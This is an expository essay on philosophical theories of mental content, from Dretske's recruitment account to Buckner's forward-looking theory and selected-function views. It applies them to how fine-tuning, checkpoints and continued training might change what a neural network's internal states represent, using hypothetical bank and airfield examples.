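# Does later learning change what an AI model's internal states mean? Fine-tuning, in-context learning and attributed goals

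## What does it mean to say that learning fixes what an internal state is about?

In the philosophy of mind, a theory of content explains why a mental state is about one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* opens with the example of a thought that is about blossoms forming and not about the sun shining or pigs flying. Learning-based theories hold that a state's learning history fixes, at least in part, what the state is about. The American philosopher Fred Dretske worked out the best-known version in the 1980s, using laboratory rats and thermostats as examples.

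The idea that learning fixes what an internal state is about raises a problem for artificial neural networks, the computer systems behind current AI, because engineers often retrain them for a new purpose. If the first round of training gave a network's internal states their content, the second might change that content, or it might only change how the network uses the states. Deciding between these possibilities takes terms from both philosophy and machine learning.

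### Content, vehicle and error

The content of a state is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is correct or mistaken. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a cook's thought that each person at dinner needs 150 grams of pasta. The thought is correct if they do and mistaken otherwise. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as a pattern of firing in a brain or the activity of one unit in a network. The same vehicle can carry different contents. For example, the letters "barn" mean a farm building in English and a child in Swedish, and the difference is due entirely to how each language uses them.

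Misrepresentation occurs when a state is active and the thing it is about is absent. Someone sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The vehicle is presumably some neural state, its content is *cat*, and the state is wrong because the newspaper is not a cat. Philosophers spend a lot of time on such cases, partly because many think that a state that could never be wrong would not represent anything. Misrepresentation also helps explain everyday events, as in Shea's example of a man who misses his train because he thought it was not yet eight o'clock.

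The simplest theory of content, on which a state is about whatever causes it, cannot account for error. If newspapers sometimes cause the cat state, the theory counts newspapers as part of what the state is about, so the state is not mistaken when a newspaper causes it. Jerry Fodor, a persistent critic of Dretske, made this famous as the disjunction problem, so called because the content becomes "cat or newspaper". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a fox in poor light that sets off the state dogs normally set off. The theory needs a reason to say that the state is about dogs and wrong in this case, rather than about dogs-or-foxes and right.

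Measuring correlations does not settle what an internal state is about. If a state were about whichever condition is most probable when it is active, it would never be about "dog" rather than "dog or fox", because "dog or fox" is always at least as probable. Shea adds that a brain state usually correlates best with other brain states, which are seldom what it is about, and that an animal may sensibly rely on a state that only slightly raises the probability of a predator nearby. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, discuss cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell's activity correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of surface texture, and correlation gives no reason to prefer one of these. They also describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. That person reaches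 left for things on the right, yet their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anybody else's, so a lack of information isn't what makes those states wrong.

Machine-learning researchers tend to use "representation" for any internal encoding of data, which is harmless for engineering but does not solve this problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that the problem gets worse with scale, citing a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models allow more chance correlations between their internal activity and any property of interest.

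### Recruitment

Dretske's answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), was to add a historical condition to the correlation. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) explain his account with his example of a rat in a Skinner box, a cage where pressing a lever brings food only while a light is on.

The account begins with indication, Dretske's word for dependable correlation. On his strict definition, a state C indicates a condition F if the probability of F, given C and the usual background conditions, is one. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door as long as nothing else in the neighbourhood rings doorbells. If squirrels there start pressing the buttons, the ringing no longer indicates this. When the light in the rat's cage goes on (F), some state of the rat's visual system (C) comes on with it. At this stage C indicates that the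 light is on but has no influence on whether the rat presses the lever.

The rat eventually presses the lever by chance while the light is on and gets food, which never happens when it presses in the dark. Over many trials, C comes to cause the pressing movement, M, which it did not cause before. Dretske calls this recruitment, meaning that learning gives an internal indicator control of behaviour because of what it indicates. Many other states were active in the rat during those trials, but C gained control of the lever because it was active when the light was on and the food depended on the light. From then on, in Dretske's words, C "acquires, thereby, the function of indicating F". Anything with a function can fail to perform it. If the beam of a passing torch later sets off C while the cage light is off, C misrepresents, because its function is still to indicate that the light is on.

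Dretske tried to make the word "because" precise by separating two questions about behaviour. Lockery and Stich illustrate them with a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day warms up. The first question is what made the door open. Heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. The second is why anyone wired a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps it was to cool the house, to let the dog out in warm weather, or as a joke. Dretske calls the first kind of cause triggering and the second structuring. Content belongs to the second kind of explanation, because the fact that C indicates the light helps to explain why the rat's nervous system is wired so that C leads to this movement rather than another.

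It also matters that the representation performs its function because of what it represents. Dretske's *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984) made this point earlier with the example of a picture of a black horse. Someone can use the picture to cover a hole in the wall, but then it doesn't matter that it shows a horse, and a picture of a white cow would work just as well.

Animals mostly seem to learn by strengthening connections they already have, whereas an engineer who builds a thermostat joins parts that had no connection before. The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. When experimenters paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, the slug's gill response to that neuron grew stronger, but its response to an unpaired neuron did not. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske can accept this, since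 his account needs only an explanation of why one connection grew stronger and the other didn't. The same reasoning applies to artificial networks, where training also adjusts connections that exist from the start.

Critics doubt that recruitment narrows the candidates to one. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, lists other things the rat's state indicates: that the city's power grid is working, that the experimenter has closed a switch, that pressing the bar will now produce food. He agrees that the power grid drops out but sees no way to choose between the light and the food. Lockery and Stich extend the objection with one of Dretske's own examples, birds that learn to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies and afterwards also avoid viceroys, a harmless species that looks the same. If the bird's state is about whatever caused the punishment, it is about foul-tasting monarchs only. By the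 same reasoning, a rat whose presses produce food on only some of the lit trials would have a state about only those flashes, which they find absurd. If the state is about everything the bird cannot tell apart from a monarch, it is also about viceroys, and the bird never makes a mistake.

This is a serious problem for accounts that try to explain contents as fine-grained as those of human beliefs, which were Lockery and Stich's target. It is less serious for the coarser claim that learning history rules out candidates that played no part in the learning. That claim is enough to raise the question of what further learning does.

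Accounts of this kind make content depend on the past, so two physically identical systems could differ in what their states are about. In Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, a bolt of lightning hits a swamp and, by pure chance, turns the matter there into an exact physical duplicate of a living person. On a strictly historical theory, nothing in the duplicate's head is about anything. Shea, as Landau and Keren report, accepts this for the duplicate's first moments, but holds that its states would gain content as it dealt with its surroundings and learned from the results. In his own theory, learning from feedback is one of several processes that can give a system functions, and through them contents. He also notes that a new vehicle often ends up representing the thing that caused it to develop, as when meeting a stranger for a few minutes leaves someone able to recognise that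 stranger.

None of this settles when the history that fixes a state's content ends. Dretske had earlier tied content to an initial learning period, and Fodor objected that nothing marks where such a period ends. On theories of selected function, a state's function is to produce the kinds of past effects that explain why it exists or persists. These theories need an account of whether new training replaces an old function or adds to it.

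### How networks learn

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a value computed from the total. The network stores its weights, and training adjusts them. A program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the difference. Activations are the temporary values the network computes for a particular input. A feature is a unit, or a direction in those activations, that responds to some property and can affect the output. A direction is a fixed mixture of many units' activations, so a feature need not correspond to a single unit. In Dretske's terms, an active unit or pattern can play the part of C, and the weights play the part of the connections that learning strengthens.

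A language model learns in stages. Pretraining is the first long phase, in which the model learns to predict text, typically by guessing the next word or word fragment across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, often with far less data and a narrower aim, and it changes the weights. In-context learning is improvement at a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, the text a user gives the model, with no change to the weights. For example, given a few customer messages, each followed by the name of the right department, a model may label the next message correctly.

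Fine-tuning therefore resembles the rat's training fairly closely, since outcomes strengthen some connections and weaken others. In-context learning resembles it much less. Dretske described recruitment as a lasting change in wiring that gives a state control of a movement it did not control before, and it is not obvious how a prompt could make such a change.

### What further learning can do to a state

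When a trained network learns something new, at least three things might happen to one of its internal states. The first is content change, in which the state persists but comes to be about something else, much as the English word "meat" once meant food of any kind and came to mean animal flesh. The second is a new use, in which the state keeps its content but comes to drive different outputs. The third is replacement, in which the network stops using that state and another takes over its role.

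An observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell these apart, because different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. Looking inside helps only if we can identify a vehicle without mentioning its content, for instance by its position in the network. Otherwise "the same vehicle with a new content" and "a new vehicle" describe the same event. Shea treats the ability to identify vehicles independently of their content as essential. It lets him explain why representations tend to come and go one at a time, when otherwise a change in everything the system represents would be just as likely.

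Content change and new use are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because putting a state to a second use sometimes gives it a second content and sometimes doesn't. The worm *C. elegans* has a balancing reflex that would interfere whenever it moves forward, and the motor signal that drives it forward also cancels the reflex. Shea reads this signal as carrying two contents, roughly *move forward* for the muscles and *forward movement under way* for the reflex. By contrast, he assigns a single content, number, to the human sense of approximate number. An area of the parietal cortex appears to register how many items are present, whether tones, flashes or objects, and people can report the result by pressing a button or moving a slider. Shea argues that a single content explains how people manage these tasks better than a separate content for each kind of item and report would,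 particularly when they compare a count of tones with a count of dots. So a new output connection alone does not show whether a state's content has changed. That depends on which contents best explain how the system succeeds at what it does, and theories differ on how to work that out.

### A bank's message sorter

Suppose a bank uses a network to sort messages from its customers. Engineers have trained the network so that activity in one unit, R, sends a message to the fraud desk. Of every 1,000 messages that activate R, 900 report fraud and 600 come from distressed customers, so at least 500 must belong to both groups. Both kinds of message are much rarer in the bank's mail as a whole, so activity in R raises the probability of each.

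Based on correlation alone, R could be about fraud, distress, or fraud-or-distress, and how often R is wrong depends on which one it is. In every 1,000 activations, R misrepresents 100 times if it is about fraud, 400 times if it is about distress, and at most 100 times, possibly never, if it is about fraud-or-distress.

Dretske's account favours the reading on which R is about fraud. Training connected R to the fraud desk because R went with reports of fraud, and the customers' distress had no part in deciding which messages the desk should get. Dretske's strict definition requires a probability of one, and R reaches only nine hundred in a thousand, so the example needs a looser kind of indication, on which a state only has to raise the probability of what it indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds hints of a looser notion in Dretske's writings, along with several of his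 arguments against adopting one. One could also raise a doubt like Stich's about whether R is about fraud or about messages that belong at the fraud desk. For the comparison that follows, we can take R to be about fraud after the first training.

The bank now fine-tunes the network to send distressed customers to a human agent. Three things might happen to R.

In case A, the same messages activate R in the same proportions as before, but R now also drives the new output, which passes a message to a human agent. R is presumably useful there because 600 of its 1,000 activations come from distressed customers. Is R still only about fraud, with a second use, or has it acquired a second content, like the worm's motor signal? If it has, then when a calm customer reports a stolen card, R is right about fraud but wrong about distress.

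In case B, fine-tuning retunes R's inputs. Afterwards, of every 1,000 messages that activate R, 850 come from distressed customers and 500 report fraud. These figures are the same whether R is still about fraud or has come to be about distress, but R's error rate depends on which it is. If R is still about fraud, it is wrong 500 times in 1,000, and the bank has spoiled a good fraud detector. If it is now about distress, it is wrong only 150 times, and the bank has turned it into a decent distress detector.

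In case C, none of the fine-tuning messages activate R, and its weights don't change, while other parts of the network learn to pick out distressed customers. Is R still about fraud simply because nothing has happened to it? Would it still be about fraud after ten more rounds of training that never activated it?

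## If learning never ends, which part of it fixes content?

Before Dretske explained content by recruitment, he held a simpler theory of how learning fixes it. According to *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), an internal state is about whatever it was perfectly correlated with during learning, and mistakes become possible only after learning is over. This theory requires learning to have an end. Neural networks are a good place to ask whether that end matters, because a developer can say exactly when training stopped, whereas nobody can say when a child finishes learning what a bird is.

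### The learning period

Dretske's (1983) *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* summarised the argument for psychologists and brain scientists. He begins with information, which has to meet the same strict standard as indication. For an internal state N to carry information about a property F, P(F|N) must equal 1.

He gives reasons for not accepting a lower probability. Suppose 0.9 were enough, and a signal made it 0.91 probable that an object is red and 0.91 probable that it is round. If the two properties are independent, the probability that the object is both is about 0.83. The signal would then carry the information that the object is red and the information that it is round, but not that it is both. Copying causes a similar problem, because the probability can fall to 0.83 after two copies even if each copy met the standard.

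Dretske argues that eyes and ears can meet the requirement of a probability of 1, because people always work out such probabilities against background conditions they hold fixed. A voltmeter counts as reliable even though its spring could in principle weaken, much as a refrigerator counts as empty even though there is dust in it.

Information in this sense is never false, so Dretske brings in learning to make room for error. To teach a child what a bird is, adults show her birds and other things and tell her when she gets it right, until some structure in her head responds consistently to birds. Structures of that type now have the function of carrying the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has activated a structure of the same type, which misrepresents it as a bird. Dretske compares this to blue ink on a map, which stands for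 water even where the mapmaker has mistakenly used it for dry land.

The lessons can also separate properties that always occur together. All the water a child meets contains oxygen atoms, but so do rust and air, and she doesn't call those "water", so her state is not about oxygen atoms. Dretske adds in passing that her concept may become more refined "as time goes by". That is surely true of children, but it makes it hard to say when the learning period was.

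### Fodor's objection

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, objected that nothing principled marks the end of Dretske's learning period. Adults correct a child's use of "bird" less and less often, but no clear point separates practice from real use. Learning can also continue well into adulthood. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, points to research on experts, who can keep getting better at telling things apart for decades.

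Even with an agreed end date, learners make mistakes before it. If the child called a bat a bird in her second lesson, her state was not perfectly correlated with birds during the learning period. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, considers counting as genuine learning only those situations in which the learner develops a perfect indicator, and remarks that there may be none. One possible reply, in the University of Houston course handout *Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6*, is that a learner's early errors are only errors of behaviour, in which it does something bad for itself, and no state with a content is wrong yet. This is consistent, but it means that a child who calls a bat a bird in the last lesson is not mistaken about the bat, while a child who does so the next morning is.

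The most damaging part of the objection concerns things that never happened during the lessons. Suppose no airplane flew over while the child was learning, and one activates her bird state a week later. Nothing relevant in her head has changed in that week, so an airplane would have activated the state during the lessons too. The state went with birds alone only because no airplane came by. On this reasoning, the state is about birds-or-airplanes, so the child makes no mistake when the airplane activates it.

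Dretske cannot easily reply that only the actual cases count, because he denies that lucky correlations carry information. If D's telephone happens to ring whenever A dials B's number, he says, the ringing carries no information about A's call. A correlation with birds that held only because there were no airplanes seems lucky in the same way.

He could appeal to the fixed background. Perhaps an airplane is as irrelevant a possibility in a windowless nursery as the weakening of the voltmeter's spring. Buckner describes the 1981 theory in roughly this way, with error arising only when the state occurs outside the environment in which its owner acquired it. This would account for error in a child who leaves the nursery, but not in one who learned about birds in a garden under a flight path. It also makes error depend on a change of environment, so the end of learning no longer plays any part.

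### Functions instead of a period

Dretske changed his approach in a 1986 paper, "Misrepresentation", which relied on functions and their failures, as his later account of recruitment did. If someone fills a car's tank with water, the fuel gauge wrongly reads full, and it could do so on its first day. Misrepresentation on this view requires no learning period, provided that states in animals can get their functions without an engineer.

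Dretske's example from nature, which Cummins also discusses, is a kind of marine bacterium with tiny internal magnets. The magnets line the bacterium up with the earth's magnetic field, and in the northern hemisphere this sends it downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. A southern bacterium, whose magnets point the other way, swims up and dies if someone moves it north. Its magnets misrepresented something if their function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, but they worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske thought that nothing in so simple an organism determines which function the magnets have.

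In more complicated animals, he thought, learning determines what a state is about. An animal might have a state R that makes it flee from some danger. At first, a bright light activates R. Because a certain tone often accompanies the light, the tone starts to activate R too, and later perhaps a smell does. R has indicated the danger throughout, but it hasn't indicated any one of these triggers throughout. So R is about the danger, and it is wrong when a harmless tone activates it. This argument relies on continued learning, which was a problem for the 1981 theory.

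Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, found two gaps in Dretske's proposal. One is whether R's triggers have to change or merely be able to change. A sheltered animal may never have met any trigger but the light. If only actual changes count, its R may be about the light, and its ability to learn hasn't ruled that out. If possible changes count as well, Dretske has departed from his own view of doorbells, on which squirrels make no difference if they could ring the bell but never do.

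The other gap is that R keeps indicating danger through years of learning only if every new trigger is a real sign of danger. Slater calls an animal that meets this condition the Perfect Learner, and no such animal exists. Real animals develop aversions to harmless foods that merely tasted unfamiliar, attack any provocative-looking object that turns up after they have been hurt, and keep avoiding things long after the danger has gone.

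Her criticism succeeds against the argument as Dretske gave it. A defender could relax the requirement and say that R is about danger as long as enough of its triggers were signs of danger for fleeing to be worthwhile overall. Mistakes during learning would then be ordinary. But once P(F|N) may fall below 1, a state correlates to some degree with many more properties, and reward, as Buckner argues, does not single one of them out. This makes Stich's doubt about the rat's light and food more serious.

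Cummins thinks Dretske's appeal to functions never helped explain what fixes content. Dretske accepts that R has the function of indicating something only if R would correlate with it under optimal conditions, so only the choice of optimal conditions rules out the wrong candidates. If both mice and shrews activate a state, its function is to indicate mice alone only if shrews wouldn't activate it under optimal conditions, which is what needed explaining. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, similarly concluded that Dretske's 1988 attempt to join correlation to function fails, though he thought the way it fails points towards a better theory.

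Manfredi and Summerfield (1998) judge Dretske's theory less harshly, at least when they compare it with Fodor's. They separate the minor problem of a loose fit between a state and what it is about from the major problem of explaining how a state can be about something that isn't there. They construct a reply to Fodor on Dretske's behalf and conclude that it does not ultimately solve the major problem, but that it is as good as Fodor's own answer to a similar challenge. Roughly, Fodor's theory is that shrews activate the mouse state only because mice do, while mice would still activate it if shrews didn't.

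Cummins has a story that is a problem for both Fodor's theory and the learning period. A tribe needs a mouse for a potion, but mice are so rare that perhaps nobody has seen one for generations, so the children practise on shrews. One of them, Broomhilda, knows that mice work in the potion and shrews don't, though she couldn't recognise a mouse. Cummins takes the state she acquires to be about mice. But its connection to mice is no more basic than its connection to shrews, since she would have neither without the other. In her lessons, the state was correlated only with shrews, so on the 1981 theory it would be about shrews.

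Appealing to functions fixes one fault, because it allows a state to be wrong at any point in its owner's learning. It leaves open which of several correlated properties the state is about, which was the harder half of Fodor's objection. Manfredi and Summerfield's comparison gives reason to think that Fodor did not solve that problem, but no reason to think that Dretske did.

### Where the learning is headed

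Buckner finds the beginnings of a different theory in the 1986 paper. If a state's triggers keep changing, its content may depend on where the changes are heading. His theory covers systems that find their own mistakes by predicting what they will sense next. As a model, he uses a neural network that the neuroscientists Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers designed to simulate the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. The network predicts the next sensory input from the present one, then adjusts its weights according to the difference between the prediction and the actual input.

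The network has fewer units in its middle layer than in its input, so it cannot memorise everything and must group things together. Learning separates the network's responses to patterns that lead to different outcomes and merges its responses to patterns that lead to the same outcomes. Over time the groupings tend to settle on features that reliably occur together in the environment, such as those of a kind of animal. Buckner describes each such resting point as having a basin around it. Once a grouping is inside the basin, further corrections will very probably move it towards that resting point.

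Buckner defines the content of a state in a given environment as the property that the state, if it changes at all, is systematically likely to indicate better through error correction. He writes F for what the state responds to now and F+ for what it is heading towards. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she said "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so past correlation gives no reason to think her state was about cats only. Buckner says it was about cats even then, because correction would predictably bring it closer to indicating only cats, and so she was mistaken about the tiger. Her later learning makes the state more accurate without changing its content.

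All the parts of Fodor's objection look less serious on this theory. A state can have its content before learning finishes, or even if learning never does, so nobody needs to identify when learning ends. Mistakes along the way drive the process. An airplane would have activated the child's bird state during the lessons, but the state is still about birds if she would later learn to leave airplanes out.

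Buckner argues that a learner can detect her own errors without any influence from the future. Someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack and to have feathers, and notices when it doesn't. She is comparing present input with expectations from earlier learning, and she needs no idea of where her corrections will end up. Buckner leaves out supervised learning, in which a person or a program supplies the right answer on each trial, because whoever supplies the answers has already settled what counts as correct, which a theory of content should explain. A language model's pretraining is closer to what he has in mind, because the next word of the text shows whether the prediction was right.

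Not every learner has contents of this kind, and a state's content can still change. Frogs that will keep snapping at pellets whatever happens don't have them, because no experience will make their states pick out flies. A state might also sit midway between two basins and split in two. Or a run of unlikely corrections might move it from one basin to another, in which case, Buckner says, its content changes somewhere along the way.

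Buckner also draws on an experiment he ran with the biologists Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber. Ravens hide food, and they behave differently when another raven can see them do it. Sceptics had long said that the birds might be responding only to the direction of a rival's gaze. The experimenters taught ravens to look through a peephole to steal food that a person had hidden. The ravens then hid food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven, with no other raven present. They behaved as they did when a rival was watching through an open window, though there was no gaze to follow. Buckner concludes that the ravens' state had been about seeing all along. The result is good evidence for that content, but a theorist who thinks the past fixes content could also accept it, by saying that the state was useful to ravens because it correlated with being seen.

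### Can the future fix a function?

Shea had raised two objections to forward-looking functions before Buckner's paper came out. On the forward-looking view, a system's functions are the outcomes that learning, natural selection or the organism's own survival would tend to preserve if the system produced them.

He objects that there are too many such outcomes. Whether a behaviour will help an animal survive depends heavily on the circumstances, and an act that looks useless may help through a string of accidents, as happens to the cartoon character Mr Magoo. Almost any outcome would be stabilised in some circumstances, whereas far fewer actually helped in the past.

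Buckner has a partial answer. His definition fixes an environment and counts only the direction in which correction is systematically likely to go, which excludes freak sequences of events. But the answer is only as good as the description of the environment, and it depends on the environment staying much the same.

Shea also objects that future effects cannot explain present behaviour. The fact that learning reinforced a behaviour last year helps to explain why an animal does it now, but the fact that learning will probably reinforce it next year does not. Buckner can reply that, on his account, content rests on the learner's present tendency to correct itself, which can cause things now. This explains corrections well, but it explains the original behaviour less well. When Buckner explains why his daughter called the tiger a kitty, he mentions the fur, whiskers and tail that she had already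 learned to associate with cats. The direction of her future learning helps to show that she made a mistake, but it did not make her say "kitty".

### A network that stops and starts

Suppose a developer trains a network on video from a camera at an airfield. The network predicts each frame from the frames before it, and a training program adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. One internal state, N, becomes active when a bird crosses the picture, and the network then predicts flapping wings. Small drones sometimes activate N as well. The developer stops training in March, releases the network, and resumes training in September.

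The March halt in training provides the definite date that the 1981 theory needs and a child's learning lacks, but nothing makes that date a principled end of learning. Drones activated N in the last week of training, so N was never perfectly correlated with birds. A drone that activates N in April would also have activated it in February. The date may have been chosen to fit a budget or a launch plan, neither of which has anything to do with N. Once training resumes in September, the halt was only a pause, so either N's content was settled for six months and then unsettled again, or N had no settled content all summer.

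Developers also save copies of a network's weights during training, called checkpoints. Suppose a colleague releases the January checkpoint while the original continues training. Just after the release, the two networks have practically the same weights, and a drone activates N in both. On the 1981 theory, N is wrong in the released copy, where learning is over, but in the original the drone helps to settle what N is about. It is hard to believe that continued training could make this difference. Dretske's later account avoids this result, because N has the same functions in both copies, namely those it had gained by January.

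On Buckner's theory, a checkpoint doesn't get its own content just by being a checkpoint. Suppose that of every 1,000 activations of N, drones cause 200 in January, 80 in March and 20 after a further year of training on the same kind of video, and birds cause the rest. If learning moves N towards indicating birds throughout, N is about birds at all three checkpoints, and it is wrong in 200, 80 and 20 of every 1,000 activations. If each checkpoint's N were about whatever activates it at the time, it would never be wrong. Comparing checkpoints requires finding the same vehicle in each. Buckner matches a pattern of activity to its nearest counterpart after each single correction, but between checkpoints saved months apart, the nearest pattern may not be the one that N turned into.

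The months between March and September are harder for Buckner to account for. The released network still predicts frames, and its predictions still fail when a drone goes by, but nothing adjusts its weights. His definition includes the words "if it is revised at all", which suggests that N keeps its content while nobody is training the network. Yet he denies such contents to frogs because they cannot correct themselves, and he holds that no agent can have contents finer than it could learn to discriminate. A downloaded copy that the customer cannot train seems to be like the frog. If the system includes the developer's training program, it is a learner between rounds of training. The question of what the system includes hardly comes up for an animal, because whatever corrects its states is in the same head as the states.

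What N comes to mean also depends on what the developer does in September. More airfield video would sharpen N towards birds, because drones don't flap and the predictions would keep failing. But the developer might switch to cameras so far away that birds and drones both look like drifting specks. In that video they would lead to the same next frames, and learning would tend to merge them, so N would shift towards small flying things in general. If in July the developer is 70 per cent likely to choose the airfield video, N would have no definite content then, because Buckner requires one direction to be overwhelmingly more likely than the others. A decision in August would then give N definite content, although nothing in the network had changed.

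Part of the trouble is that the developer, by choosing the video, takes on some of the role that Buckner didn't want a supervisor to have. The network finds all its own errors without any labeled frames, but the developer has still picked the point where its learning settles.

The best solution is probably to judge content relative to a given environment, as Buckner's own phrase suggests. N is then about birds relative to the airfield video, and what it would come to indicate on video from distant cameras is a separate question. The decision in August does not by itself change what N is about, because the "likeliest future" is the one that would follow if training went on with the same kind of data, whatever the developer plans. This leaves open which environment is the network's own. A raven's environment is the place where it lives, but a network's could be the video it learned from, the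 video it may learn from next, or the video its customers record. The natural choice is the video it learned from, but that makes content depend on the network's history, which the theory was meant to avoid.

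## Does new training replace an old function or add to it?

If a state's content depends on its history, we need to decide which part of that history counts. A network may go through pretraining, several rounds of fine-tuning and years of use, and a single unit may be useful for something different in each period. Philosophers of biology have argued about the same problem for decades, because feathers, bones and eyes also have long histories in which their uses sometimes changed.

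Theories of selected function define something's function by the past effects that explain why it exists or persists. They take a state's content to be roughly what must be true for those effects to succeed. If a state in a rat's brain has the function of making the rat eat, the state is about food, because eating benefits the rat only when there is food. So retraining that gives a state a new function may also give it new content, and whether the old content survives depends on whether the old function does.

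### Original history

On the original-history view, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection first favoured it. This explains how a trait can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased kidney cannot filter the blood, but filtering is still its function, because that is what kidneys did for the animal's ancestors. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the main theories of selected function, wrote that her definition "looks to history rather than merely to present properties or dispositions".

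The view has trouble with traits that are no longer useful. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) discuss the human appendix, which once housed bacteria that broke down cellulose, the tough material in plant cell walls. People no longer need to digest cellulose. If that were still the appendix's function, almost everyone's appendix would be failing to perform it. Biologists call such traits vestigial and treat them as having no function.

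Other traits seem to have changed roles. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, gives several possible cases. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate, and the organs some eels use to stun prey may have begun as a way to sense it. If only the first round of selection determines function, the function of bones is to store phosphate, and supporting the body is a side effect.

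Few defenders of selected functions have held so strict a view. Millikan's and Karen Neander's definitions don't limit when the selection took place, so bones can have both functions. But under such a definition, the appendix still counts as having a function it has lost.

### Modern history

Godfrey-Smith proposed his modern-history theory in 1994 to deal with these cases. On his theory, a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has recently maintained it, however it first arose. Helping animals to stand and move is one function of bones, because bones have recently had that effect. The appendix no longer has the function of helping to digest cellulose, because it hasn't recently done that for anyone.

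Godfrey-Smith added that the trait must have helped the larger system that contains it. *Etiological Theories of Function* (Buller, 1998) explains why with a gene in fruit flies. In males that carry one copy, the gene disables the sperm that lack it, so 95 to 99 per cent of the working sperm contain it. This explains why the gene persists, but males with two copies are sterile or die young, and biologists don't count disabling other sperm as a function. Ordinary training gives a weight little opportunity to persist at the network's expense in this way, because the training program adjusts every weight according to the error of the whole network.

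Paul Griffiths, who defended a similar theory, tried to define "recently". His period is long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, we would expect a useless trait to have begun to shrink, as eyes do in cave animals. A trait that has been useless for that long is vestigial, even if it hasn't shrunk.

If this theory applies to training, a second round of training can replace a state's function, add another or leave its functions unchanged. The result depends on which of the state's effects have helped to keep the state as it is since the second round began.

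### Learning as selection

Applying it to training takes some argument, because natural selection works over generations and the bank's message sorter has no offspring. Shea makes room for individual learning with what he calls a "very modern history" theory. On his definition, an output F is a stabilised function of a system if "producing F has been systematically stabilized" in at least one of these ways:

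- (i) F contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it.
- (ii) F contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce F.
- (iii) The system is an organism, and F contributed directly to its staying alive.

The three clauses can give conflicting results. A rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres gets a new function under clause (ii), although pressing the lever does nothing for its survival or its offspring. The word "systematically" excludes lucky accidents, and "directly" narrows the criteria further. When a monkey reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it learned to reach, but only getting the grape does so directly.

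The bank's network isn't an organism and doesn't reproduce, so only the learning clause applies to it. Shea also recognises functions that come from a designer's intentions, but he sets them aside because a theory that explains content cannot start from the contents of a designer's mind. The bank's engineers certainly intended the network to send fraud reports to the fraud desk, which gives the network as a whole a function but doesn't determine what the unit R is about.

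Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, apply selection to parts of a brain. They imagine a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things aren't. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. Because the rat gets food only from the red things, its brain keeps the first connection and eliminates the second. The surviving connection then has the function of causing the rat to eat, because that effect explains why the brain kept it rather than the other. On the usual version of the theory, activity in the surviving connection is about food. On Neander's version, which gives more weight to what the state responds to, it is about red things. This is the same doubt Stich raised about the rat's light and food, and selection within a lifetime doesn't remove it.

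Garson and Papineau think that outlasting rivals is enough to give something a function, so connections between neurons can have functions even though they don't make copies of themselves. Many philosophers had thought that copying was necessary. Critics replied that on Garson and Papineau's view hardness would be a function of rocks on a beach, since the hard ones outlast the soft ones. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, answers that the rocks don't affect one another's chances of lasting, whereas connections in a brain do. When experimenters covered one eye of a newborn kitten, most cells in its visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye. When they deprived both eyes, the cells remained responsive to both. Disuse alone would not produce that difference, so the connections must have been competing.

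The critics then gave examples of rocks that do affect one another, such as those grinding together in a tumbler or a landslide. Garson has since conceded that the landslide example requires him to revise his theory substantively.

How training changes one weight in a network also depends on the other weights. Suppose two connections, with weights a and b, feed one output equal to a + b, the correct output is 1, and b starts at 0. If a is already 1, there is no error and training doesn't change b, but if a is 0, training increases b. Still, training mostly enlarges and shrinks weights and rarely eliminates one, so "selection" fits the rat's two connections better than it fits a network. Shea's learning clause avoids this difficulty because it requires only feedback that shapes what the system does.

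### Keeping both functions

Garson writes that a connection that wins such a competition gains a new function "in addition to functions it may have had previously". So a retrained unit might keep its old function and gain a new one.

Harriet Fagerberg objected that this lets a trait have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system evolved to make animals pursue things like food and sex, but a drug user's learning may give the same system the function of pursuing cocaine at the expense of both. Garson accepts this and thinks a good theory of function should allow it, just as a good theory of belief should allow people to hold contradictory beliefs. He adds that older theories also allow conflicting functions, since selection can favour aggression in individual water striders, a kind of insect, while working against it at the group level.

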